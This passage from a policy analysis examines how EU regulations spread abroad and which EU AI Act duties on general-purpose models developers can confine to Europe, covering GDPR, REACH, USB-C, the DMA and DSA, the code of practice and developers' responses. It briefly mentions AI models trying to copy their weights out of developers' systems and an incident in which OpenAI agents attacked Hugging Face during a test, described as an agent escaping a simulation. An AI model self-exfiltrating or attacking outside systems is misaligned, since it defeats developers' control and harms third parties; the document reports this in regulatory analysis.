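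Removing a tracker does not give a visitor enforceable rights. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* compared privacy policies from April and October 2018 against nine GDPR requirements, using 150 websites popular in the United States, none of them run by an EU company. By October, the policies of 52 sites met most of the requirements for European visitors, but only 10 did so for Americans. The average site's policy met 3.0 of the requirements for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans.

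In April 2018 Airbnb's privacy policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. The January 2019 version offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". A few words like these can limit a right to some users. Many sites rewrote their policies because of the GDPR, so a study that measured only how much the text changed would have overstated what Americans gained.

In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found more evidence that European rules spread. In their sample, 75 percent of firms used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. The sample had 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. This result conflicts with the less favourable findings less than it seems to, because the firms were different and a single policy can reserve some rights for Europeans, as Airbnb's did. Still,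 Marotta-Wurgler and Davis did find European protections in policies for Americans, more often where compliance was cheap.

The researchers disagree more directly about why the protections spread. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their results fit the usual explanation, the cost of running separate systems for Europeans and everyone else. Frankenreiter tested this explanation on the 70 sites in his sample that had strengthened their policies. If this cost were decisive, small sites should have been more likely to treat everyone alike, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the fixed cost of a second system. So should sites with a larger share of European visitors. He found no significant relationship with the European share, and larger sites more often gave Americans the same rights. He suggests that some companies wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy.

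Seventy sites is a small sample, and their trackers might show a different pattern. In the data from Peukert and colleagues, less popular sites accounted for most of the reduction. But Frankenreiter's result weakens the assumption that a uniform policy must be the cheapest. In the terms of the previous section, a famous company may extend European rights because *L* is low or negative, even if *D* is not high.

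The strongest predictor in the study by Marotta-Wurgler and Davis was whether the firm had a physical presence in the EU. In the NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. That would be a de facto effect, but it would depend more on people inside the firm than on production costs. However, an office in the EU can also bring a firm's dealings with non-Europeans under the GDPR, so some of these firms may simply have been obeying the law.

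### Privacy laws in other countries

The GDPR's influence on governments is easier to see, although the most quoted number overstates it. *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) counts every country that passed a law between 1973, when Sweden did, and March 2025, including the EU's own members. The average was 3.3 new countries a year over the whole period and 5.4 a year since 2020, which implies that more than 140 countries already had a law when 2020 began. Laws older than the GDPR can't be copies of it, though some drew on its predecessor, the EU's 1995 privacy directive.

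The total also depends on the definition. At about the same time, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted 28 fewer countries for a directory of comprehensive privacy laws, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*.

Revisions of data privacy laws are more informative about the GDPR's spread than the total number of laws, because a government that replaces an old law has to choose a model for the new one. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concluded that revisions had become more important than countries' first laws. In December 2024, for example, Albania's parliament replaced a 2008 law with one that explicitly follows the GDPR.

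According to CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps the GDPR's spread, governments prefer European-style laws because many of them share Europe's concerns about privacy and because they want data to keep flowing between their countries and Europe. The GDPR restricts exports of personal data, but the European Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country whose protections it considers adequate. Companies there then don't need special contracts to handle data from European customers. As a candidate for EU membership, Albania also has to adopt EU law.

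None of these reasons depends on local companies lobbying for the law, so the evidence favours Greenleaf's explanation of the foreign copies over Bradford's. It also suggests that the GDPR is a limited guide to how other laws spread, because a government that copies it may gain easier access to European data, and few EU laws offer a comparable benefit.

The Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, according to *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. If the EU relaxes its law, countries that copied the original could end up with stricter rules than Europe has, because copying the law does not oblige them to adopt later EU changes.

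### Chemicals and phone chargers

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, came into force in 2007. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year in the EU generally have to register it and supply safety data. The EU can also restrict dangerous substances or require companies to get permission to use them. In 2006, when the law was nearly complete, the American company Dow Chemical announced that it would comply with REACH in its operations worldwide.

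REACH's safety testing requirements and its ingredient restrictions create different incentives. Testing is mostly a fixed cost, so Dow can reuse the results in Brazil for almost nothing. Restrictions affect production, because a company that keeps selling the old formula elsewhere may need a separate line or storage tanks and has to keep the two versions apart until they reach the customer. Long supply chains make this harder. A paint manufacturer may not know which cars will end up in Germany, but it doesn't need to if it uses a compliant pigment for all of them.

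Dow's announcement is consistent with this, but it is only one company's statement of intent. It can't have meant full compliance everywhere, because a plant in Texas that sells only to Texans has nothing to register with a European agency. The promise could cover safety data and the choice of ingredients, but the announcement doesn't show how many products Dow later changed.

Governments copied REACH too. South Korea passed a registration law in 2013 so similar in design that the industry calls it K-REACH, and Turkey adopted its own version in 2017. Turkey has a customs union with the EU and exports heavily to it, which gave it a strong practical reason to use the same system.

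A company's response to the USB-C rule is easier to verify, because the port is visible on the phone. The European Parliament approved the common charger rule in October 2022. Later that month, Apple's head of marketing, Greg Joswiak, said the company would have to comply. The next iPhone had a USB-C port in every country.

Apple could have made a second version of the iPhone, since it already varies the hardware between markets. iPhones sold in the United States since 2022 have no SIM tray, while Chinese models have room for two SIM cards. But a different port would have required separate cables and accessories as well as separate phones. The loss from using USB-C everywhere was modest. Apple gave up licence fees on accessories for its old connector, and some customers had to replace their cables, but many already owned a USB-C charger. For the iPhone, *D* was probably well above *L*.

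Apple might eventually have moved the iPhone to USB-C without the EU rule, since it had already switched its laptops and several iPads. The rule may have only brought the date forward. That still counts as a de facto effect for an American who bought an iPhone in 2023, although a smaller one than if Apple had intended to keep its old connector indefinitely. Other governments have passed similar rules, including Saudi Arabia, whose requirement took effect in January 2025.

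### Platform rules that stayed in Europe

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, treat their competitors and the businesses that depend on them. For instance, a gatekeeper may not favour its own products in search results. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and requires platforms to explain how they moderate posts and target advertising.

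In 2022, shortly before the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) were final, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that much of their content would not have a strong de facto effect outside the EU. They expected that platforms could cheaply behave differently in different countries, such as by charging different prices, and that the prohibited practices might be very profitable. They made an exception for mergers, because the Commission can block a merger worldwide. They also thought the DSA's disclosure rules might spread if platforms didn't have to reveal anything damaging. They noted that if Google had to publish its whole search model, websites could exploit it to climb the rankings, and Google might have to keep a separate algorithm for Europe.

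Apple's response to the DMA fits the main prediction closely. In March 2024 Apple updated the iPhone's software to let people install apps from rival app stores, but only in the EU. Apple checks the country of the customer's account and the location of the phone, so it can apply two sets of rules with the same software.

Apple had to do engineering work to separate the markets, but applying the DMA worldwide would have cost it much more. Its App Store charges commissions of up to 30 percent on many digital purchases, and developers can avoid those commissions by selling through a rival store. Apple has also argued that apps from other stores expose users to more fraud and malware, which gave it another reason to treat the European version as a concession to regulators.

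The DSA also led Meta to treat Europe differently from other markets. In August 2023 the company gave Europeans the option of seeing short videos and search results that its recommendation systems had not personalised. It also began keeping every advertisement shown in the EU in a public archive for a year, whereas its archive of old advertisements in most other countries was largely limited to politics and social issues. This is evidence against the suggestion that disclosure rules would spread, because Meta could easily sort advertisements by country and publishing information about European ones didn't oblige it to publish anything about American ones.

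Governments have shown more interest in the DMA than companies have. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed to a British bill with many of the same features, and to growing support in the US Congress for new competition rules. Britain passed its law in 2024, but the American proposals failed. Japan also passed a law in 2024 to open up smartphone software to competition. Apple allowed rival app stores there when the law took full effect in December 2025, nearly two years after it did so in Europe. There was no sign that Apple would have made the change in Japan without the law.

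### Whether influence varies by sector

In articles from 2014 and 2015, the political scientist Alasdair Young argued that the EU's influence as a global regulator varies considerably between policy areas and depends on the structure of the international market. His 2014 article stressed the limits of the EU's influence on international food safety standards.

The four cases support him on the main point. A theory based only on the size of the EU market would not easily explain why every iPhone customer got the new port but only Europeans got the new app stores. But the cases also suggest that a policy area can be too broad a unit of analysis. Apple faced both rules within about eighteen months, with the same European customers, but made a separate European version of only one product because the costs were different. Facebook treated parts of a single law differently, extending the settings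 worldwide but keeping the legal duties in Europe.

Market structure matters partly because it affects those costs. A chemical manufacturer has difficulty keeping two versions of a product apart because its customers resell it across borders. Apple controls both the phone and its main app store, so it can decide country by country what software to allow on the phone. The DMA also targets profits that come from this kind of control. Rules designed to reduce a dominant company's income will tend to have a high *L*, and the company will try hard to limit them to the places that require them.

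The evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured the GDPR's effect on many companies and found it more modest than the announcements of 2018 implied. For REACH, the best-known example is an announcement. A systematic study of chemical products might likewise find that REACH has less influence than it appears to, or it might show that production costs make it harder to maintain separate versions of chemicals for different markets than separate privacy policies.

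| Rule | Ease of splitting | Spread through firms | Spread through law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Easy for policies and user rights, harder for shared data systems | Partial: Microsoft extended the main rights, but few sites gave Americans most of the protections | Wide, though many privacy laws are older |
| REACH | Easy for registration, often hard for ingredients | Plausible, with Dow's promise as the main example | Close copies in South Korea and Turkey |
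| USB-C | Possible but costly | Strong: every new iPhone changed | Some similar rules, including Saudi Arabia's |
| DMA and DSA | Easy, by account and location | Weak: Apple and Meta confined major changes to Europe | Laws similar to the DMA in Britain and Japan |

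## Which duties on AI models can be confined to Europe

The AI Act attaches several duties to a single model, and a developer can meet some worldwide and others only in Europe, as Apple did with the rules on ports and app stores. Limiting a duty to Europe would cost almost nothing in some cases but would require a second model in others.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 sets out four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives them as they stood on 27 July 2026:

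- to keep technical documentation of the model and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- to give information about the model's capabilities and limitations to downstream firms, meaning those that want to build it into their own AI systems;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used in training, on a template from the AI Office.

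Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform downstream firms if they publish the weights and details of the model's architecture and use. This exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must evaluate the model, including by having testers deliberately try to make it do harmful things (adversarial testing). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

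The detailed procedures are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten commitments for developers of systemic-risk models. Following these commitments does not conclusively prove that a signatory complies with the Act.

Developers carry out some duties on AI models once for each model, some separately in each place they offer the model, and some by preparing documents for EU regulators.

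| Duty | Kind of work | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Once per model | Only by launching elsewhere first |
| Weight security | Once per model | Not if it uses the same weights elsewhere |
| Copyright policy | Mostly once per model | Only by training a second model |
| Safeguards on outputs | Per deployment for filters, once for trained behaviour | Filters easily, trained behaviour at some cost |
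| Release decision | Per deployment | Yes, by withholding or delaying the model |
| Documentation for authorities and downstream firms | Paperwork | Yes, very cheaply |
| Training-data summary | Public paperwork | No, because anyone can read it |
| Safety framework | Paperwork about company-wide processes | The document more easily than the processes |
| Model Reports and incident reports | Paperwork | Yes |

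### Testing and protecting the model

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a systemic-risk model on the market. Samwald and colleagues require that testers have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and be at least as good at drawing out its capabilities as the people who might misuse it. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The signatory must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified.

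A developer can't run these tests for Europeans only, because the results describe the model. If Larkfield, the invented Canadian developer, sells the same model at home, its Canadian customers get a tested model too. But Larkfield could launch in Canada before running the tests. The Council of the European Union's text of the Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the EU, so the deadline for testing is the European launch. Larkfield could launch in Canada in March, spend four weeks on the tests, and launch in Europe in April. Canadians would then use the model for four weeks before it had completed the European assessment.

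Larkfield would then lose a month of European sales, and some European customers might go to a competitor. A developer that wants to launch everywhere on the same day has to finish testing before it launches anywhere, so in practice the European deadline applies worldwide.

Testing a model protects people only if the developer acts on the results. Suppose evaluators find that a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The developer could retrain the model to refuse, which would give customers everywhere the safer version, or it could filter only European accounts, which would leave Canadians with no benefit from the test.

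Weight security is even harder to confine to Europe. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the code, signatories must protect the weights at least against insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of the developer's systems, and against outside groups without state backing. The code's benchmark for such a group is roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and background checks on staff who could reach them.

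A developer that uses the same weights everywhere has to protect them everywhere, because a thief needs only one copy. Guarding servers in Frankfurt more closely than servers in Virginia would leave the same model exposed in Virginia. The developer also has to start protecting the weights before the European launch, since it can't undo an earlier theft. The main exception is a model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, because stealing it would give the thief little that is new.

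These duties reach customers outside Europe almost automatically, but it is doubtful that Europe is the reason developers follow the practices. *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief by Prović and Soder (2025), points out that the required safety framework resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. Risk management, model evaluation and cybersecurity were also common in earlier international agreements. The brief concludes that the code does less to export new European rules than to formalise emerging international norms and give them legal weight. Prović works at the AI Office, so she isn't disinterested, but an official hoping to promote the EU's influence would have had more reason to claim the opposite.

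Under the code's security measures, signatories have to explain how far their protections match international standards or other guidance. The code gives the example of a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. A developer that followed RAND's advice in every country could appear to be applying EU rules worldwide even if those rules had not influenced it.

### Copyright and training data

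Prović exempts only the copyright duties from her claim about international norms, because they reflect existing EU law. A developer that adopted them worldwide would therefore be following distinctively European rules.

EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out in an appropriate way. After an opt-out, a company needs the owner's permission, except for scientific research. Article 53 requires a model provider to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

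Recital 106 extends the policy to training outside Europe. According to the Council of the European Union's text, a provider that places a model on the EU market should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. Otherwise a developer could gain an advantage in Europe by training somewhere with weaker copyright rules. The law firm Steptoe interprets the duty the same way in its guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024).

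One legal objection to this is that copyright is territorial, so American law normally governs copying on a server in Oregon. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article lacks, and Article 53 contains nothing about where training happens. The best reply is that the Act sets a condition for selling the resulting model in Europe, without making the copying in Oregon an infringement of EU copyright. A food law can similarly set conditions for imported meat without governing farms abroad.

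If the recital holds, the developer faces the early fork that Siegmann and Anderljung described. It can train a single model for everyone without the opted-out works, or train one model without them for Europe and another with them for everywhere else. It would train two models only if the opted-out works improved the non-European one enough to pay for a second training run and the upkeep of both.

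The cost of splitting therefore favours a worldwide effect, but enforcement may be too weak to produce one. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has fulfilled its copyright obligations but does not review the training data work by work, so a developer could have a satisfactory policy on paper and apply it loosely. Copyright owners can still sue, but they first need to find out that a developer used their work, and a court has to decide which country's law applies.

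Parts of the copyright policy are easier to confine to Europe. Prović describes five measures in the code's copyright chapter, which cover web crawling and ways to reduce the risk of infringement. A filter that stops a chatbot from reproducing song lyrics can operate in Europe alone, whereas a change to how a crawler collects pages affects every model trained on those pages.

The training-data summary is harder to confine to Europe because it is public. It should list the main collections of data and describe other sources in general terms, so that copyright owners and others can enforce their rights under EU law. A novelist in Chicago can also read it, and might use it in an American lawsuit. A developer could block American visitors to the page, but anyone in Europe could send them a copy. The developer can avoid publishing a summary for the model it sells in America only by staying out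 of Europe or by selling a different model there.

Americans get this information without the developer deciding to extend a European standard to them. This resembles Scott's territorial extension more than Bradford's account, in which a firm applies one standard everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining two.

### Filters, features and release dates

Signatories must use safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and withstand attempts to defeat them. Samwald and colleagues' examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first.

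The developer can switch many of these measures on by country. A filter on inputs or outputs is usually separate software that runs alongside the model, and the developer of an online service already knows roughly where its customers are. Trained refusals cost more to confine to Europe because the developer has to make, test and maintain a second variant of the model, though making one is far cheaper than repeating the whole training. Filtering the original training data is the most expensive to confine, for the same reason as the copyright opt-outs.

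Even a cheap filter may be poorly suited to use in Europe alone, because the harm it is meant to prevent can reach people far from the user. The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Someone in Canada could use an unfiltered model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a filter on European accounts would not stop them.

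The code's definition of a model strengthens this argument. Signatories assessing systemic risk generally have to consider every version of a model that contributes to it, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer with a filtered European version and an unfiltered Canadian one may find it hard to justify the overall risk to the AI Office. It could reply that the Act covers only what it offers in the EU, and neither the Act nor the code clearly settles whether a version sold only abroad counts. But a developer that wants to avoid this dispute has a reason to filter everywhere, even if filtering only in Europe would be simple.

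Regional control also fails once a developer publishes the weights. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but the weights remained free to download. A licence can forbid Europeans to use a model, but it does little to stop someone who has already downloaded it. A developer planning an open release therefore has to choose one set of safeguards for all users, who may later remove them.

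The duty governing release decisions appears at first to apply worldwide. Signatories promise to proceed with a model's development, market release or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

Only part of this promise is limited to Europe. "Market" means the EU market, so a developer can withhold a model from Europeans while Americans use it. "Development" has no such limit, and the code defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else. Read literally, the promise requires a signatory that finds an unacceptable risk to stop developing the model, wherever its laboratory is. But signatories make these promises to show that they comply with the Act, and a developer that abandons its plans to release a model in Europe can argue that it no longer has to show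 compliance for that model.

Developers also write much of the test themselves. For each of the four named risks, they have to define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must justify their criteria and allow a safety margin, but the code doesn't set a single level of danger at which every developer has to stop. A developer could therefore apply the same release policy in every country and still be following a standard it largely set itself.

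A developer can delay a European release without building a second model, but it loses some sales. If a safeguard makes the product only slightly worse, applying it everywhere may therefore cost less than a long delay in Europe. If the safeguard would block a popular feature, the developer might launch the feature in other countries and leave it out of the European product.

### Documents for Brussels

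The duty to keep technical documentation is the easiest to confine to Europe. According to the European Commission, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and the AI Office sees it only on request. Customers abroad don't need to know it exists. A developer based outside the EU also generally has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which has no effect on anyone elsewhere.

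Downstream firms receive a separate set of information, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and the technical requirements for building it into a product. The Act defines a provider by reference to the EU market, so a Canadian firm that sells only to Canadians appears to have no claim to this information. Larkfield gave its Canadian customers the European form anyway. It would have had more reason to keep two forms if the European one had contained details a competitor could use.

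The safety framework is harder to separate from the rest of the company. It must describe the developer's risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Signatories review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate.

The framework describes how a whole company, with a single board, makes decisions, although a developer could write one version for Brussels and another for everyone else. One way to meet the code's requirements on responsibility is to give a board committee oversight of systemic risk and assign a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products to monitor it. It would be odd to give that executive authority over the European version of a model but not over the same model in America.

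Protection for whistleblowers is easier to confine. Prović notes that earlier drafts of the code had their own whistleblower provisions, while the final text relies on the EU's whistleblower directive, which probably wouldn't protect an employee in the United States. The code does mention a policy of not retaliating against staff, but only as an example of what indicates a healthy risk culture.

A Model Report is the main document in which a developer describes a systemic-risk model to the AI Office. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes its safeguards, security measures and evaluation results, and outlines how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. The developer includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law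 requires redactions.

The main deadlines, from the safety chapter and the Act, are:

| What the developer sends to the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Two weeks after it does, or after this becomes foreseeable |
| Safety framework | Five business days after internal approval |
| Model Report | By the EU launch, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
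| Updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Two days |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days |
| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or of a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
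| Final incident report | 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident |

The deadlines for first reports run from the moment the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not require a death or injury to occur in Europe, so a developer may have to report a death in Toronto to the EU. The Act does not require the developer to tell Canadians about incidents in Europe.

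A developer can send all of these documents to Brussels without changing anything elsewhere, but it has to run the tests it reports. It also has to look for incidents in order to meet the incident deadlines, and signatories have to consult sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. A developer would struggle to limit that search to Europe because it doesn't know in advance where its model will cause trouble. Some of the work behind the reports is therefore likely to cover the whole world.

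The public sees less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Whatever they publish is available to everyone, as the training-data summary is.

### One assurance package for several regulators

A developer that could submit its reports only to EU regulators might still prefer to reuse them elsewhere. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, imagines a compliance team preparing its first Model Report, which it can write for Europe alone or in a form that regulators in other countries can also interpret and accept. Christoph argues that if meeting the European requirements costs less than preparing separate evidence for each country, the European approach can spread without other governments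 formally adopting it.

He thinks evaluation, documentation and incident reporting are most valuable as parts of one process. Evaluations produce claims about risk, documentation lets outsiders check those claims, and incident reports show where the evaluations were wrong.

Christoph wants the AI Office to standardise how developers report evaluations while leaving them free to choose their methods. Each summary would identify the version of the model, the access that evaluators had, how they drew out its capabilities, the statistical tests they used, and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then check the evaluation against the regulator's own standard without ordering a repeat. He warns that if developers submit free-form reports instead, each country will create its own template and the team may have to prepare five packages.

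He acknowledges that much of what this requires is missing. Evaluation methods are changing faster than formal standards, and there are few qualified evaluators. The European standards bodies are working mainly on high-risk systems such as medical devices, not on general-purpose models. He also expects the argument to work best in countries that import AI. A government with industrial ambitions may pay more for a domestic testing regime to build local expertise.

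Christoph's evidence from the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting is weaker than it looks. The draft is meant to align with a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that it covers only high-risk systems, and that the duty to report incidents with systemic-risk models is separate. The guidance may indicate what the Commission would like to do for such models, but it doesn't make their incident reports reusable abroad.

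A complete Model Report is also awkward to share because it contains details of the model's design and the developer's plans. The AI Office has to keep these details confidential. A developer would want similar protection before sending the same report to five governments, and may prefer to share only a summary of the evaluations.

The economic argument also depends on someone outside Europe wanting the evidence. If no regulator or customer asks for it, the developer's cheapest option is to send nothing. If Australian regulators ask for evaluation results, the developer saves money by reusing its European summary. But if an Australian law requires the developer to supply those results, the disclosure is due to that law, and the EU rules influence only its format.

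### Models that never reach the European market

The duties depend on the developer placing the model on the EU market. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that happens, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those purposes before release. A developer that sells a model only in Canada generally has no duties under the Act for that model, however powerful it is.

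A model can count as being on the market even if customers never use it directly. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a product available in the EU has placed the model on the market. The recital exempts "purely internal processes" only if they aren't essential to a product or service for other people and don't affect anyone's rights. The European Commission therefore treats some internal use as placing a model on the market.

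Suppose Larkfield offers a chatbot in Europe and keeps its strongest model in-house. If its researchers use that model only to study how models learn, the model probably falls outside the Act. If it checks every answer before the chatbot sends it to a European user, the service depends on the model, and the Act probably covers it under the Commission's interpretation. Using the model to write the chatbot's software or to generate training data for the next model is harder to classify. Larkfield could do either job without the model, but perhaps not well enough to compete.

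Recital 97 also states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because they could do so much harm. This makes the boundary less certain, because it might mean that the exemption for internal processes doesn't apply to these models. Or "relevant" might refer only to duties that apply anyway. The recital then repeats the exclusion for research before release, so even the broader reading can't cover everything that happens in a laboratory.

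The code deals with earlier stages more directly. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. Signatories must run lighter tests at points they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, count a model's life from "the start of the large pre-training run". A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, because developers usually know in advance how much compute they will use.

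Freshfields, an international law firm, links the guidelines' early starting point to a duty to assess risks and secure the model throughout its life cycle. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, however, argued in September 2026 that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models and testing before release, so incidents in controlled tests may not be covered. The question had become pressing after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI agents during a test.

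Both views can be correct for many models. Under recital 97, a developer that places a model on the EU market must comply even if the model was previously excluded as research, and may then have to account for how it tested and protected the model during development. If the developer never brings the model to Europe, this requirement does not arise, and Huijts's gap remains.

The views conflict when a test goes wrong while the developer still plans a European launch. The European Commission's *Recital 115* covers serious incidents that result from the "development or use" of a model, and the code's reporting commitment applies throughout the model's life. Both support a duty to report. The exclusion in Article 2 supports Huijts's view, and it has more legal force than a recital or a voluntary code. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as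 testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which fits poorly with an agent that has escaped from a simulation.

The Commission can enforce its own interpretation of when the duties begin, but its guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The answer will affect how far the rules can spread. A duty that applies before release is difficult to confine to Europe, because at that stage there is usually one model and no customers to sort by country. If the duties begin only at the European launch, the developer can use the model internally, or sell it elsewhere, before it has to meet them.

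### How a model differs from a charger or a privacy setting

A second version of a model's weights would be expensive, as a second version of the iPhone's port would have been. But the EU's charger rule specified exactly which port Apple had to fit, and Americans who bought the phone in 2023 could see the change. Much of the AI Act's effect depends on developers' own risk judgements. American users can't see whether a chatbot was tested for Europe, and the developer can replace the model or change its safeguards a month later.

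A developer can turn a filter on or off for each account, much as Facebook can with its privacy settings. Those settings mainly concern the account holder's own data, so Facebook could protect Europeans without doing the same for Brazilians. But a filter that blocks help with biological weapons protects people who may never use the model. Someone in Brazil with the unfiltered version could still endanger Europeans, so the developer has a reason to apply the filter there that Facebook didn't have for its privacy settings.

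A powerful model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, and someone can steal it before the first European customer signs up. By contrast, the EU loses little by waiting until Apple sells an iPhone with the wrong port, because a prototype harms nobody in Apple's laboratory.

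## What the leading AI developers have done

By October 2026 the duties on general-purpose models had applied for fourteen months, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for two. In that time developers decided whether to sign the code, revised their safety frameworks, and kept some products out of Europe. Signatures are the easiest of these responses to count but the least useful for learning what happens to users outside Europe.

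### Who signed the code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, the French developer Mistral and several smaller European firms. The April list had 28 companies. Eight little-known companies had left since then and one had joined, but the large developers were the same.

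Some signed with open reluctance. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Mistral also signed, although its chief executive had joined other European business leaders earlier that month in asking the EU to postpone important parts of the Act by two years. This fits Bradford's view that companies follow EU standards to keep their access to the EU market, whatever they think of the rules.

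xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It therefore accepted the chapter closest to what American developers were already doing and rejected the one most rooted in European law.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. In July 2026 the company signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Meta had been labelling AI-generated images on Facebook and Instagram since 2024, so the second code was closer to its existing practice. The company evidently objected to the obligations in the first code rather than to signing European codes in general.

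None of the major Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, is on the Commission's list. Like Meta, they still have to comply with the Act for the models they offer in the EU.

A signature also doesn't guarantee compliance. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published the training-data summaries that the Act requires. They assessed five summaries from other developers and found four good enough, including one from the small team behind Apertus, an open-source Swiss model. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi model, failed.

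The companies had reason to delay publishing summaries of their training data, because a summary could help copyright owners sue them in America and the Commission could not yet penalise them for not publishing one. The requirement can't spread beyond Europe if companies ignore it there.

### Safety frameworks came before the code

Safety frameworks are the best place to look for a de facto Brussels effect, because a developer usually writes one for the whole company. But their timing is also the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the EU is responsible.

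The idea came from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the history. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. The main steps after that were:

- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more join later.
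- November 2024: the first draft of the EU code appears.
- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks around the time of the next summit, in Paris.
- July 2025: the Commission publishes the final code.
- September 2025: Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy.
- May 2026: OpenAI publishes a second framework to explain how it meets its legal obligations.

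At Seoul the companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The Seoul deadline explains the rush in February better than the code does, although the code also appeared in 2025.

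European influence could in principle have started earlier. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that developers of foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and Anthropic would have known this when it published its policy three months later. But the Parliament's text was general and did not include the central mechanism of Anthropic's policy, which requires specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of capability. In August 2024, three months before the first draft of the code, METR made its first comparison of the published policies and found that they already included such thresholds, along with security for model weights and conditions for halting development.

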